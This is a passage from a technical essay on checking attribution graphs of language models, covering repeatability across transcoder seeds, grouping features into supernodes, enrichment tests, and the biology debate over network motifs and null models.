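If both runs chose their 55 nodes at random from the same 550 candidates, they would share about 55 × 55 / 550 = 5.5 nodes, with a standard deviation of about 2. Chance therefore can't explain 30 shared nodes. But beating chance is easy, because some nodes appear in almost any graph for a given prompt. If 15 of the 30 are tokens, outputs and error nodes that both graphs were bound to include, then each run has 40 other nodes, of which they share 15. The Jaccard index for these other nodes is 15/65, or 0.23.

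If the runs used different transcoders, the count also depends on how the researcher matches features. Suppose the 30 shared nodes are the ones that pass the 0.7 cosine rule. The remaining 25 in each run may include 12 pairs with a cosine of about 0.6 that have the same effect on the output when the researcher switches them off. Counting these as matches gives 42 shared nodes out of 68, an index of 0.62. If instead 5 of the original 30 pairs pass the cosine rule but have different effects, only 25 of 85 nodes are shared and the index falls to 0.29.

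*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of output test alongside the cosine. In the image model it studied, the share of matched pairs that passed rose between layer 6 and layer 11, so a cosine of 0.7 may be better evidence in some layers than others. One-to-one matching also underestimates the overlap if one dictionary has a single "Texas" feature where the other has three narrower ones. Comparing groups of features can solve this if the researcher forms the groups without looking at the result.

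The Jaccard index counts every node equally, whether central or marginal. A weighted version adds up the smaller of each node's two influence scores and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If the 30 shared nodes carry 90 percent of the influence in both graphs, and each carries the same amount in both, the weighted index is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, compared with 0.375 without weights. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only one could make the graphs look much more or much less alike than they are.

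A high overlap also means little unless the comparison is a real repeat. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features feed into linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activity. From the middle of the model onwards, its graphs for neighboring layers overlap with a Jaccard index of about 0.9. Those graphs share a prompt and many early features, so the overlap shows how little each layer adds. It doesn't show whether a new prompt or a new dictionary would give the same result.

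### A repeat protocol

An auditor should decide before any repeats what would count as the same finding. For the Dallas prompt, it might be a path from features about Dallas through features about Texas to "Austin". Then the auditor can change one thing at a time:

| Change | Keep the same | What it means if the finding disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the transcoder with a new seed | Prompt, dictionary size, thresholds | The finding depends on one dictionary's choice of features |
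| Reword the prompt at least five ways | Transcoder, thresholds and the model's answer | The model may use another mechanism, or the finding was about the wording |
| Prune at several thresholds | Transcoder and prompt | The finding relies on borderline nodes |
| Halve and double the dictionary size | Prompt, thresholds | The features have split or merged, or were never a natural unit |

After that, a few runs should change everything at once, because Méloux and colleagues got a wide variety of circuits when they varied several settings together. The report should give the overall overlap and how often the finding survived each type of change. "The Texas step appeared in 9 of 10 rewordings but only 2 of 5 seeds" is more useful than a single average.

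For the threshold test, *CIRCUS* (2026) adapts stability selection to attribution graphs. It prunes the same graph in many ways and scores each edge by the share of versions that keep it. This takes little compute, but the score lacks stability selection's limit on false edges, because the versions come from thresholds a researcher chose, not from random samples. The score also largely repeats how influential the edge was in the original graph, since an edge that survives strict pruning will usually survive looser pruning too.

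The seed test requires different starting values. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all the sparse autoencoders in its public collection started from the same seed. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's training setups, many transcoder features stayed close to their random starting points. Two transcoders trained that way from the same seed could match on features that training had barely changed, even if their training data differed.

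Training a second transcoder takes a lot of compute, and an auditor who relies on public transcoders may not have another one trained with a different seed. A reasonable substitute is a graph of the model's neurons for the same prompt, which doesn't use a transcoder. If the Texas step also appears in that graph, it can't be an artifact of the transcoder's seed.

A single pass mark would be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, but none of their three averages reaches that level. That standard would be even harder to meet for attribution graphs from different transcoders, because most of the active features may have no close match. A finding that holds for groups of features shouldn't be rejected because the overlap between individual features is low.

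### Stable and still wrong

Repeats detect only errors that vary from run to run, so a method that always returned an empty graph would pass every stability test. They also wouldn't reveal the errors that all the DREAM5 methods made on yeast, because those came from an assumption about mRNA levels that is present in every run.

Colby and colleagues found that the more stable of two methods can even be the less accurate one. With all the *E. coli* data, the averaged version of CLR was more accurate than the plain version but less stable. With more than 60 percent of the conditions removed, the reverse was true.

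Kang and colleagues' results also give no reason to treat a reproducible edge as a confirmed one. GRNBoost2 reproduced 41 percent of its edges across the two retina datasets, but only about 4 percent of its retina edges appeared in a database of regulation in that tissue. For T cells, it reproduced just 3.4 percent of its edges, while 14.6 percent appeared in the matching database. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the databases are so incomplete.

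Attribution graphs have their own repeatable errors. Error nodes and frozen attention will probably hide much the same steps after a new seed or a new wording. If the cross-layer transcoder in the Copenhagen example skipped steps that the model takes, retraining it is likely to produce the same shortcut. Ten graphs could then all contain the same two-step path from "Copenhagen" to the answer, and only an experiment on the original model could show that the model takes more steps.

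## Grouping thousands of nodes into readable units

A finding about a group of features can still hold with a different transcoder even when most of the individual features do not reappear. Groups are also much easier to read, so researchers usually sort the important nodes of a pruned graph into labeled boxes before presenting it. The boxes become part of the explanation, so a badly chosen box can mislead a reader even if every edge behind it is correct.

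Biologists divide their networks into modules, groups of genes that seem to do a job together. They have several methods for finding modules and have run a large blind test of those methods. Interpretability researchers first grouped features by hand and have recently begun to automate this, but they have few established ways to check the groupings.

### Finding modules in the wiring

Community detection algorithms look for sets of nodes with more connections among themselves than chance would produce. Many of them maximize a score called modularity:

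Q = Σ [ L_c / m − ( d_c / 2m )² ], summed over all modules c

Here m is the number of edges in the network, L_c is the number of edges inside module c, and d_c is the total number of connections its nodes have. The squared term is the share of edges expected inside the module if edges were placed at random while every node kept its number of connections. For two triangles joined by one edge, m is 7, and each triangle has 3 internal edges and 7 connections. Treating each triangle as a module gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes into a single module gives 0.

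Co-expression methods group genes by how their expression varies across samples. The WGCNA package, for instance, builds a tree by joining the genes with the most similar patterns of correlation and then joining the resulting groups, and cuts the tree into modules. Genes in the same module often share a function or a regulator. But they may be grouped only because they are all typical of one type of cell, so their measured expression rises and falls with the proportion of those cells in each sample.

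These methods don't require knowledge of what any gene does, which helps in poorly studied parts of a network. They will also find modules in a random network, so a module needs other supporting evidence.

### The DREAM module challenge

*Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues, 2019) describes a blind test of module-finding methods. Teams received six human networks with the gene names hidden. The networks recorded different relationships, such as physical contact between proteins or co-expression across 19,019 tissue samples. Teams had to use only the connections to find non-overlapping modules of 3 to 100 genes.

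Nobody knows a cell's true modules, so the organizers scored the submissions with 180 datasets from genetic studies, which look for DNA variants associated with a trait or disease. A method's score was the number of modules whose genes were more strongly associated with at least one trait than the other genes in the network were. The networks came from entirely different data, so the genetic studies provided independent evidence. The organizers reserved 104 of the datasets for the final ranking so that teams could not tune their methods to them.

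Of the 42 methods for single networks, the top five scored between 55 and 60, and no other method scored above 50. The top five came from four families of method. The popular WGCNA was not competitive, probably because it uses a general clustering technique not designed for networks. A method's modularity correlated only modestly with its score (0.45). Submissions ranged from 16 to 1,552 modules per network, but neither the number nor the size of the modules predicted the score, so there was no single right level of detail.

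The methods also found different modules. Within a given network, several methods agreed well on only 46 percent of the trait-associated modules. Averaging the competitors' results had worked well in DREAM5, but here a consensus was competitive only when it combined more than 20 methods. Even then, the top methods individually found more trait-associated modules than their consensus did. Choobdar and colleagues therefore recommend running several different methods and keeping the results separate.

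A good module can point to links that single genes don't reveal. One module of 25 genes was associated with height, and independent evidence linked 40 percent of its genes to height or skeletal growth disorders. One of those genes, *BMP1*, can cause brittle bones and short stature, but the height studies had missed it.

The scoring gives no credit to real modules that affect none of the studied traits. Still, the design would suit attribution graphs. Researchers could group features by the text that activates them, then score the groups on evidence they did not use for the grouping, such as each feature's effect on the output.

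### When a shared label means little

Biologists often interpret a module by looking up what its genes do. An enrichment test asks whether a label such as "immune response" is more common in the module than in a background set. If K of the N genes in the background have the label, the probability that n random genes include at least k with the label is

P = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k to n

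where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The result depends heavily on the background. Suppose an auditor finds a cluster of 20 features, 6 of them labeled "deception". If 1 percent of the features in the whole dictionary have this label, 20 random features would include 0.2 of them on average. The cluster has 30 times as many, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 3 in 100 million.

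But a feature can appear in the graph only if it is active on the auditor's prompts. If 20 percent of the features active on those prompts have the label, a cluster of 20 should contain about 4 of them by chance. The 6 in this cluster are only 1.5 times the expected number, and about one in five random clusters of the same size would have at least 6.

The first comparison shows that these prompts activate many deception features, which would be unsurprising if the prompts were about a con artist. It doesn't show anything special about the cluster. Choobdar and colleagues call the correct background "critical" for tests like theirs, and they used only the genes in each network as the background, not the whole genome. For an attribution graph, a fair background would be the features that were active on the same prompts and survived the same pruning.

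Testing many clusters also produces false matches. An auditor who tests 30 clusters against 50 labels runs 1,500 tests, and about 75 would pass a 5 percent threshold by chance. The labels need to be independent of the grouping. If a language model reads a prompt about fraud before it labels the features, it may use the word "deception" more often than the features justify. Choobdar and colleagues similarly preferred genetic studies to databases of gene functions because it can be hard to tell whether a database drew on the same kind of data as the network.

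### Inputs that make no difference

Removing redundant inputs also makes a network easier to read. In a Boolean model of gene regulation, each gene is either on or off, and a rule sets its next state from the states of its regulators. Suppose gene C turns on whenever A or B is on. If A is on, the state of B makes no difference. In three of the four possible combinations of A and B, one input is enough to determine what C will do. When both are off, it takes two. C's effective connectivity is the average number of inputs needed across the four combinations, which is 1.25.

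*Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks* applies this measure to 63 models of regulation and signaling. Molecules with ten or more inputs typically had an effective connectivity of about 1.5, and none reached 3. An effective graph shows the same network with each edge weighted by how much it matters. *CANA*, which presents software for such calculations, uses a model of how the plant *Arabidopsis* arranges the parts of its flowers as an example. Several of the model's edges disappear from the effective graph because they never change the outcome.

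A low average can still hide a rare condition in which every input matters. If any of ten genes can turn on C, one active gene is enough to determine the outcome in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, so the effective connectivity is only about 1.01. But when all ten are off, turning on any one of them would change C. According to *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, most Boolean rules make an input redundant in some conditions and not in others. An auditor may care most about the rare condition, such as when a safeguard matters only because all the others have failed.

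The method would also need changes before it could work on attribution graphs, because features can be active to different degrees. In the earlier invented example, the "Texas" feature had a threshold of 3 and a pre-activation of 4.5, of which a "state" feature supplied 0.7. Without "state", "Texas" would still be on, so the edge between them would count as redundant in a Boolean analysis. But the activation of "Texas" would drop to 3.8, which would weaken every later feature that it supports.

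### Maps with several levels of detail

Some biologists build their summaries by hand. The best-known example is Eric Davidson's network for the sea urchin embryo, which describes how early cells become gut, skeleton and other tissues. The version his group published in 2002 had over 40 genes, and much of the evidence came from experiments that disturbed one gene at a time.

The group and its collaborators later drew the network with BioTapestry, a program that shows it at several levels. The top view shows every known input to each gene, at any time and in any part of the embryo. Lower views show a single region or cell type, with the inactive genes and edges grayed out, so a reader can see which edges operate together.

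Mapping a network at several levels of detail also lets a reader check what a summary has left out. In the cells that will form the skeleton, the gene *pmar1* represses *hesC*, which would otherwise repress several skeleton genes. A simple map could correctly show the net effect, that *pmar1* activates the skeleton genes. But a reader would need the detailed map to predict that removing *hesC* can turn on some of these genes in other cells.

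An attribution graph resembles one of the lower views, because it shows what was active on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to produce something like the top view, using the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. The main difficulty was interference. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many made little sense.

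Ameisen and colleagues got more readable results when they scaled each weight by how often and how strongly the two features fire together. But if one feature reliably inhibits another, the two almost never fire together, so this scaling shrinks an important negative weight toward zero. Narrowing the map to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems worked better, and they could interpret most of its edges.

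### How researchers make supernodes

In attribution graphs, the usual equivalent of a module is a supernode, a set of nodes that a researcher treats as one unit. Researchers need supernodes largely because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns many narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. In the graph for a prompt about the made-up National Digital Analytics Group, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. They grouped the three into one supernode because the model only had to complete the acronym "NDAG", so only the word's first letter mattered.

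Splitting can also stop a broader feature from activating on some of the cases it should cover. A transcoder might learn separate features for New York and Los Angeles, plus a "U.S. cities" feature that is active for every U.S. city except those two. An auditor who relied on the broader feature alone would miss the country's two largest cities.

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand, using whichever similarity mattered for the claim they were making. Some groups contain features that respond to similar text, and others contain features with similar effects or edges. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features by their output directions or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

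Grouping by hand is risky because a researcher who expects to find a "Texas" step may put any feature loosely related to Texas in that group. The "Michael Jordan" supernode in one graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player's name. Ameisen and colleagues included it because it was active on the name in this prompt. That may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the label can't know that the feature responds more strongly to another word.

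Labels can also be wrong even when every example seems to support them. The researchers concluded from text examples alone that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. They found the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition problem, and a concept like refusal can't be tested that exhaustively.

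Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, leaving readers to judge, and they also chose not to score their simplified diagrams. Their supernodes are therefore best read as proposals, some of which they later tested with interventions.

### Edges between supernodes

To draw an edge from supernode S to supernode T, Ameisen and colleagues combine the edges between their members:

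edge(S→T) = Σ_t [ f_t · Σ_s A′(s→t) ] / Σ_t f_t

Here s runs over the nodes in S and t over the nodes in T. A′(s→t) is the share of t's input that comes from s, and f_t is the share that comes from outside T.

Suppose a "Texas" supernode has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the supernode (f = 1), including 0.8 from "Dallas" features. The second gets 0.7 of its input from the first, 0.1 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from elsewhere, so its f is 0.3. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is then (1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 1.3, or about 0.64, whereas a plain average would give 0.45. The formula gives less weight to the second feature because it mostly repeats what the first one already detected.

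The formula can't correct for a badly chosen group. If one member of S raises a target and another lowers it, their effects cancel when the weights keep their signs. If the signs are dropped, the effects add up to a strong edge without indicating whether the group raises or lowers the target. In both cases, the diagram doesn't show that the members have opposite effects.

### Automating the grouping

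Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so doing it for thousands of prompts is impractical. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 automate the work, but each has been harder to evaluate than to build.

Probe prompting, the method behind the five-wording test described earlier, names and groups features by fixed rules. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test each feature on a few extra prompts about the original prompt's concepts and record the word where its activation peaks. One feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which made it look like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as" just before the word "capital", so the rules label it "say capital". Features with the same name and role form a supernode.

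For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, automatic grouping put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting subgraph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human-annotated version. But the automatic version used about 22 times as many features, so we would expect it to explain more. Researchers can still use these scores to measure how much a summary covers.

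Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the labels were accurate by suppressing the supernodes for one state, amplifying those for Texas, and checking whether the model's answer changed to "Austin". It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Texas supernodes and 38 of 49 with the human ones. Using the same number of random features from the same layers never worked, and choosing features by their influence worked for at most 6 states. The labels therefore contain information about what the features do. The test doesn't show that the automatic groups are better than human ones, since the difference is only two states and the groups for the other 49 states were automatic in both cases.

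A successful swap also doesn't show that the model normally uses these features to answer the question. Strongly amplifying features that promote "Austin" can produce "Austin" even if the model usually gets there another way. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, and its performance varied on other subjects. With the best choice of supernodes and strength for each pair, swaps worked 78 percent of the time for book authors but only 19 percent for painters.

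*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by which input words activate them and which output words they promote over a set of prompts. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of their input similarity and their output similarity. If two neurons respond to nearly the same words (0.9) but have very different effects (0.1), their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that promote "Austin" from neurons that respond to the same words but suppress "Austin".

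On the state capitals task, the method almost eliminated pairs of neurons with opposite effects in the same cluster. With 16 clusters, these conflicting pairs made up 0.1 percent of pairs, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering algorithm. But the clusters were poorly separated. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for clearly distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, and these scores give little reason to think any particular number is the natural one.

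Arora and colleagues tested descriptions of the clusters by having a language model predict the neurons' profiles from each description. For eight groups that people had chosen, descriptions written by a language model did about as well as an expert's on inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 versus 0.78) and better on outputs (0.81 versus 0.65). However, the language model had an advantage because its score was the best of 20 attempts.

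A description can also predict the data well and still miss what a cluster does. In a study of prompts that led Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills, Arora and colleagues concluded that a cluster labeled "urgent medication reminders" seems to support following instructions in general. Switching it off reduced harmful answers from 28 percent to zero, which was consistent with the label. But every prompt in the study was about medication, so the prompts could not test whether the label was too narrow.

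### Letting a language model draw the boxes

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use the simplest method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes a short description of each feature from five text examples and the words the feature promotes, then sorts the descriptions into named groups and revises the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features, which is cheap enough to screen many graphs.

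In the main test, the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", on 97 of them. In two of the other three graphs, the method had not grouped the relevant features, and the third had none. Amplifying the supernodes made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

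The 97 percent measures recall, not how often the method would report a step that the model did not take. GPT-5 mini receives the original prompt and the model's most likely answers, so it could guess that "Texas" belongs between "Dallas" and "Austin". Its instructions are to take group names only from the feature descriptions, but they also use states as examples of good labels. A useful control would be to give it the features from the Dallas graph with a prompt about Chicago. If it reported an "Illinois" supernode, it would be inferring the step from the prompt.

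Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs, using two tests. In one, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten text excerpts activated the group's features.

| Groups | Features per group | Correct feature | Correct excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
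| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did much better on the first test, but that test is biased toward them because it checks whether a feature's description fits its group, and the method grouped features by their descriptions. People may have grouped features with different descriptions because those features did the same job on that prompt. On the second test, which uses text excerpts instead of feature descriptions, automatic and manual groups of similar size tied.

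Both tests took their wrong options from ungrouped features, so the problem of the background set applies here too. The method leaves out features for punctuation, grammar and anything else unrelated to the prompt, and these are easy to tell apart from a group about Texas. A harder test would take the wrong options from neighboring groups, which would show, for example, whether the "Texas" and "Dallas" groups differ.

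Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores each feature's layer, position and connections. Its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps of arithmetic. The text that activates a feature may also not be enough to explain it. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Checking a summary

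A summary should make correct predictions about prompts not used to build it. If a diagram has a "Texas" supernode, the auditor can predict that it will be active when the question mentions Houston and inactive when the question mentions Oakland. Arora and colleagues came close to such a test. Across about 150 versions of the pill prompt, one cluster's contribution correlated at 0.71 with how often the model gave harmful advice. But they had formed the clusters from the same prompts, so new prompts would have been a stronger test.

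Feature splitting makes such predictions harder to score. Suppose a "Texas" supernode lists eight features, and on the Houston prompt three of them are active along with four other features about Texas. An auditor would count only three features using the fixed list, but seven using a rule such as "responds mainly to places in Texas". The rule is more useful, but the auditor should write it down before looking at the new graph, because it would be easy to broaden it afterwards to fit the results.

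The members of a supernode should also have similar effects. The share of pairs with opposite effects is a sensitive measure of similarity. In a group of six where five features promote the answer and one suppresses it, 5 of the 15 pairs have opposite effects. The suppressing feature should have its own box, since it may be the most interesting one in the graph. Effects calculated from the graph are enough for a first check. Switching off each member separately is a stronger check than switching off the whole supernode.

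Finally, a second person should group the same nodes without seeing the first person's groups. Suppose one reader puts features a, b, c and d in one group and e and f in another, while the second reader puts a, b and c in one group and d, e and f in another. The first reader's groups contain 7 pairs of features and the second's contain 6. They share 4 of these pairs, out of 9 distinct pairs in total, so their Jaccard index is 4/9, or 0.44. The comparisons with human supernodes described above each used only one human grouping per graph, so we can't tell from them whether a method differs from people more than people differ from one another.

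A summary can be correct even if two readers group the nodes differently. In the DREAM challenge, methods with similar scores often found different modules, and many of those modules were useful. For an auditor, it matters more that both readers reach the same conclusion. They may draw different groups and still agree that the model retrieved Texas before answering "Austin". If they disagree about that step, the audit report should include both diagrams.

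## Testing claims about recurring wiring patterns

A motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs in a network more often than in comparable random graphs. Unlike a module, which is one particular set of nodes, a motif appears in many different sets. If a few motifs recur throughout a network and each has a known function, a reader could understand thousands of nodes by learning those few patterns, as an engineer does with a circuit diagram.

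Biologists took up this idea in 2002 and have argued about it since, mostly over which random graphs make a fair comparison. The same question arises for attribution graphs, which will contain many feed-forward loops, the best-known motif, regardless of what the model is doing.

### Counting patterns in *E. coli*

In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) compiled 577 known regulatory interactions among 424 operons, which are groups of neighboring genes that the cell copies into a single mRNA. They searched this network for recurring patterns. In one such pattern, the feed-forward loop, a transcription factor X regulates a second transcription factor Y, and both regulate an operon Z. For example, the protein Crp regulates the gene for the protein AraC, and both proteins regulate the genes for digesting the sugar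 arabinose.

The network contained 40 such loops. To find out whether that was a lot, Shen-Orr and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks in which every operon kept its number of incoming and outgoing edges. One way to do this is to pick two edges, X1→Y1 and X2→Y2, replace them with X1→Y2 and X2→Y1, and repeat this many times. Transcription factors with many targets still have many targets afterwards, so loops that arise only because of them should also appear in the random networks. The usual summary of the comparison is a z-score:

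z = ( count in the real network − average count in the random networks ) / standard deviation of the random counts

Of the 40 feed-forward loops, 34 were coherent, meaning that X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its effect through Y. The random networks had 4.4 coherent loops on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so the observed count is about 10 standard deviations above the random average. The six incoherent loops were much less unusual, since the random networks had 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The excess of feed-forward loops remained highly significant even when the researchers removed or rearranged a quarter of the connections.

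In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) applied the method to other kinds of network. Of the 13 ways to connect three nodes, only the feed-forward loop qualified as a motif in the gene networks of both *E. coli* and yeast. It was also a motif among the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* (125 loops against an average of 90) and in some electronic chips (612 against 3 in one case). In food webs it was rarer than expected, so predators seem to avoid eating their prey's prey. Milo and colleagues suggested that the loop is typical of networks that process information. They acknowledged that the method would miss important patterns that are not unusually common.

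### A filter for brief signals

Shen-Orr and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to work out what a coherent feed-forward loop might do. Suppose Z needs both X and Y to be active. When X switches on, protein Y starts to build up:

Y(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

Here t is the time in protein lifetimes, and 1 is the level that Y eventually reaches. If the cell makes Z only when Y is at least 0.5, production starts ln 2, or about 0.69, lifetimes after X switches on. A shorter pulse of X has no effect on Z. But when X switches off, the cell stops making Z at once, because production requires both X and Y.

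A plain chain from X to Y to Z would also ignore brief pulses, but the cell would keep making Z for up to 0.69 lifetimes after X switched off, until Y had decayed to 0.5. With the loop, the cell starts making Z slowly but stops quickly, which would help a cell that should ignore brief fluctuations in its food supply.

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested this prediction in living *E. coli* in 2003. They used a fluorescent protein to track the activity of the arabinose genes while they added or removed the chemical signal that activates Crp. The genes responded late when the signal appeared but without that delay when it disappeared. The lactose genes, which Crp also controls but without a feed-forward loop, did not show the same delay.

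This is the best evidence for the motif approach, because a pattern found by counting led to a specific prediction, which an experiment confirmed. But the experiment tested one loop, whose logic biologists already knew. It doesn't show that the other loops in *E. coli* are filters, or that loops are common because they filter signals.

### The dispute over random networks

In a 2004 comment on this work, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected to the random networks. According to *Detecting Local Network Motifs* (Birmelé, 2010), they pointed out that rewiring ignores that some nodes in biological networks preferentially connect to each other and that some neighborhoods are very dense. Nerve cells, for instance, mostly connect to nearby cells. If A connects to B and B to C because all three are close together, A and C will often be connected as well. Rewiring scatters these edges across the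 whole worm and destroys most of the triangles. The real network then seems to have unusually many triangles, even if no process favored them.

The original team replied that networks built from such simple rules did not reproduce the full range of patterns in the real ones. Cycles, in which A acts on B, B on C and C on A, illustrate the disagreement. Three edges joining three nodes can point in eight ways, of which six make a feed-forward loop and two make a cycle. If closeness created the triangles and their edges pointed at random, a network with 40 feed-forward loops should have about 13 cycles, but the *E. coli* network has none. This is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks, because a cycle needs three genes that all regulate others, and most operons in the network regulate nothing.

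Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, challenged the result more directly. They counted the same 40 loops in the same *E. coli* data and generated random networks by the same method, but their random networks contained far more loops:

| Test | Real network | Random networks (average ± standard deviation) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milo and colleagues, *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
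| Konagurthu and Lesk, *E. coli* | 40 | 24.1 ± 12.3 | 1.3 |
| Milo and colleagues, yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Konagurthu and Lesk, larger yeast network | 997 | 993.5 ± 281.4 | 0.01 |

Part of the disagreement about *E. coli* may come from genes that regulate themselves. Konagurthu and Lesk used all 577 interactions, including 58 edges from an operon to itself, while Milo and colleagues used only the other 519. Rewiring can turn a self-edge into an edge between two transcription factors, which every feed-forward loop contains. Up to 58 extra edges of this kind would raise the number of loops in the random networks, though only a rerun without the self-edges could confirm that this explains the difference between the results.

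The yeast result comes from a different network, in which Konagurthu and Lesk found that most loops overlap. Of the 997 loops, 961 fall into 114 clusters, and the loops in each cluster share the same edge from X to Y. Two connected transcription factors with 20 targets in common create 20 loops at once, so the number of loops is much higher than the number of separate times the pattern arose.

Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, tried to settle the matter with a different method. An exponential random graph model gives every possible network x a probability:

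P(x) = exp( Σ θ_A · s_A(x) ) / κ

Each s_A(x) measures how much of pattern A the network contains, such as edges, highly connected nodes or closed triangles, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers estimate all the weights θ_A together, so a positive weight for triangles means that triangles are more common than expected given the other patterns in the model.

For the *E. coli* network without self-edges, the weight for feed-forward triangles was 2.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 5.0. Other things equal, an existing path from X through Y to Z therefore multiplies the odds of an edge from X to Z by about 18, though the interval runs from about 2 to over 140. Stivala and Lomi got similar results with the self-edges included and with the yeast network of Milo and colleagues. Their models also produced few or no cycles without a special rule against them,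 which supports Konagurthu and Lesk's view that the lack of cycles needs no separate explanation.

The excess of feed-forward loops in these two networks is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The method measures only a tendency to close open paths, not the number of loops, and Stivala and Lomi could not fit a model with triangles to a larger network of worm nerve cells.

### Very large z-scores

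A huge z-score may only show that the random networks are a poor comparison. In *Graph animals, subgraph sampling and motif search in large networks*, Baskerville, Grassberger and Paczuski studied networks of proteins that bind to one another in *E. coli* and yeast. Most of the patterns they counted had a z-score above 10 or below −10 when rewired networks were the null model. If nearly every pattern is far more or less common than the null model predicts, the null model is a poor baseline. Baskerville and colleagues call the value of this null model "severely limited".

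Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, also found problems in the statistics. Researchers often convert a z-score to a p-value, the probability of getting such a high count by chance, by assuming that the random counts follow a bell curve, but many of these counts don't. Under that assumption, one published z-score of 2,011.9 would imply a p-value of about 10^−878,959, but Fodor and colleagues showed that the true value could not be below 10^−20,538.

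The random networks can also differ from run to run. Fodor and colleagues ran the usual rewiring method four times on the *E. coli* network, generating 10,000 random networks each time. The p-value for the same pattern ranged from 0.011 to 10^−29. A sample of 10,000 can directly measure probabilities only down to about one in 10,000, so the smaller p-values come from the assumed curve.

Finally, the counts of different patterns depend on one another. Suppose a gene regulates five others, which form ten pairs. The gene and a pair form a feed-forward loop if one member of the pair regulates the other, and a fork if the two are not connected. Rewiring leaves the gene with five targets and ten pairs, so each additional loop means one fewer fork, except in rare cases where two targets regulate each other. In the random versions of the *E. coli* network, Fodor and colleagues found a correlation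 of −0.999 between the two counts. A paper that reports both too many loops and too few forks is therefore reporting the same finding twice.

### The same wiring with opposite behavior

Even a motif that is truly common may not have a fixed function. In Shen-Orr and colleagues' model, the delay depends on Z needing both X and Y. If either one is enough, Z switches on as soon as X does. When X switches off, the cell goes on making Z until Y has decayed. The same three edges now delay switching off instead of switching on.

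Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, showed the same for the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors both regulate the same two genes. They modeled five versions with about 30 equations each, covering the binding of proteins to DNA and the production of mRNA and protein. With steady inputs, one version passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. Two others had identical edges, all activating, but a gene needed both inputs in one version and only one in the other. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behavior.

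*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* surveys nearly 17 million on/off models of three-gene circuits, which have 104 possible wirings. Each could produce at least 12 different patterns of gene activity, and 93 of the wirings could produce more than a hundred.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that this definition of function is too narrow and that wiring does determine more general properties, such as how a circuit's possible starting states divide among its possible end states. Both claims can be true, but an auditor wants to know what a particular circuit did, which these general properties don't show.

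If wiring doesn't determine function, something other than function may explain why feed-forward loops are common. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* suggests stability, since a circuit without feedback settles after a disturbance, while a cycle may oscillate. But stability can't be the whole explanation. Each of the loop's three edges can activate or repress, which gives eight types, all equally stable, yet only two of them are common in *E. coli* and yeast.

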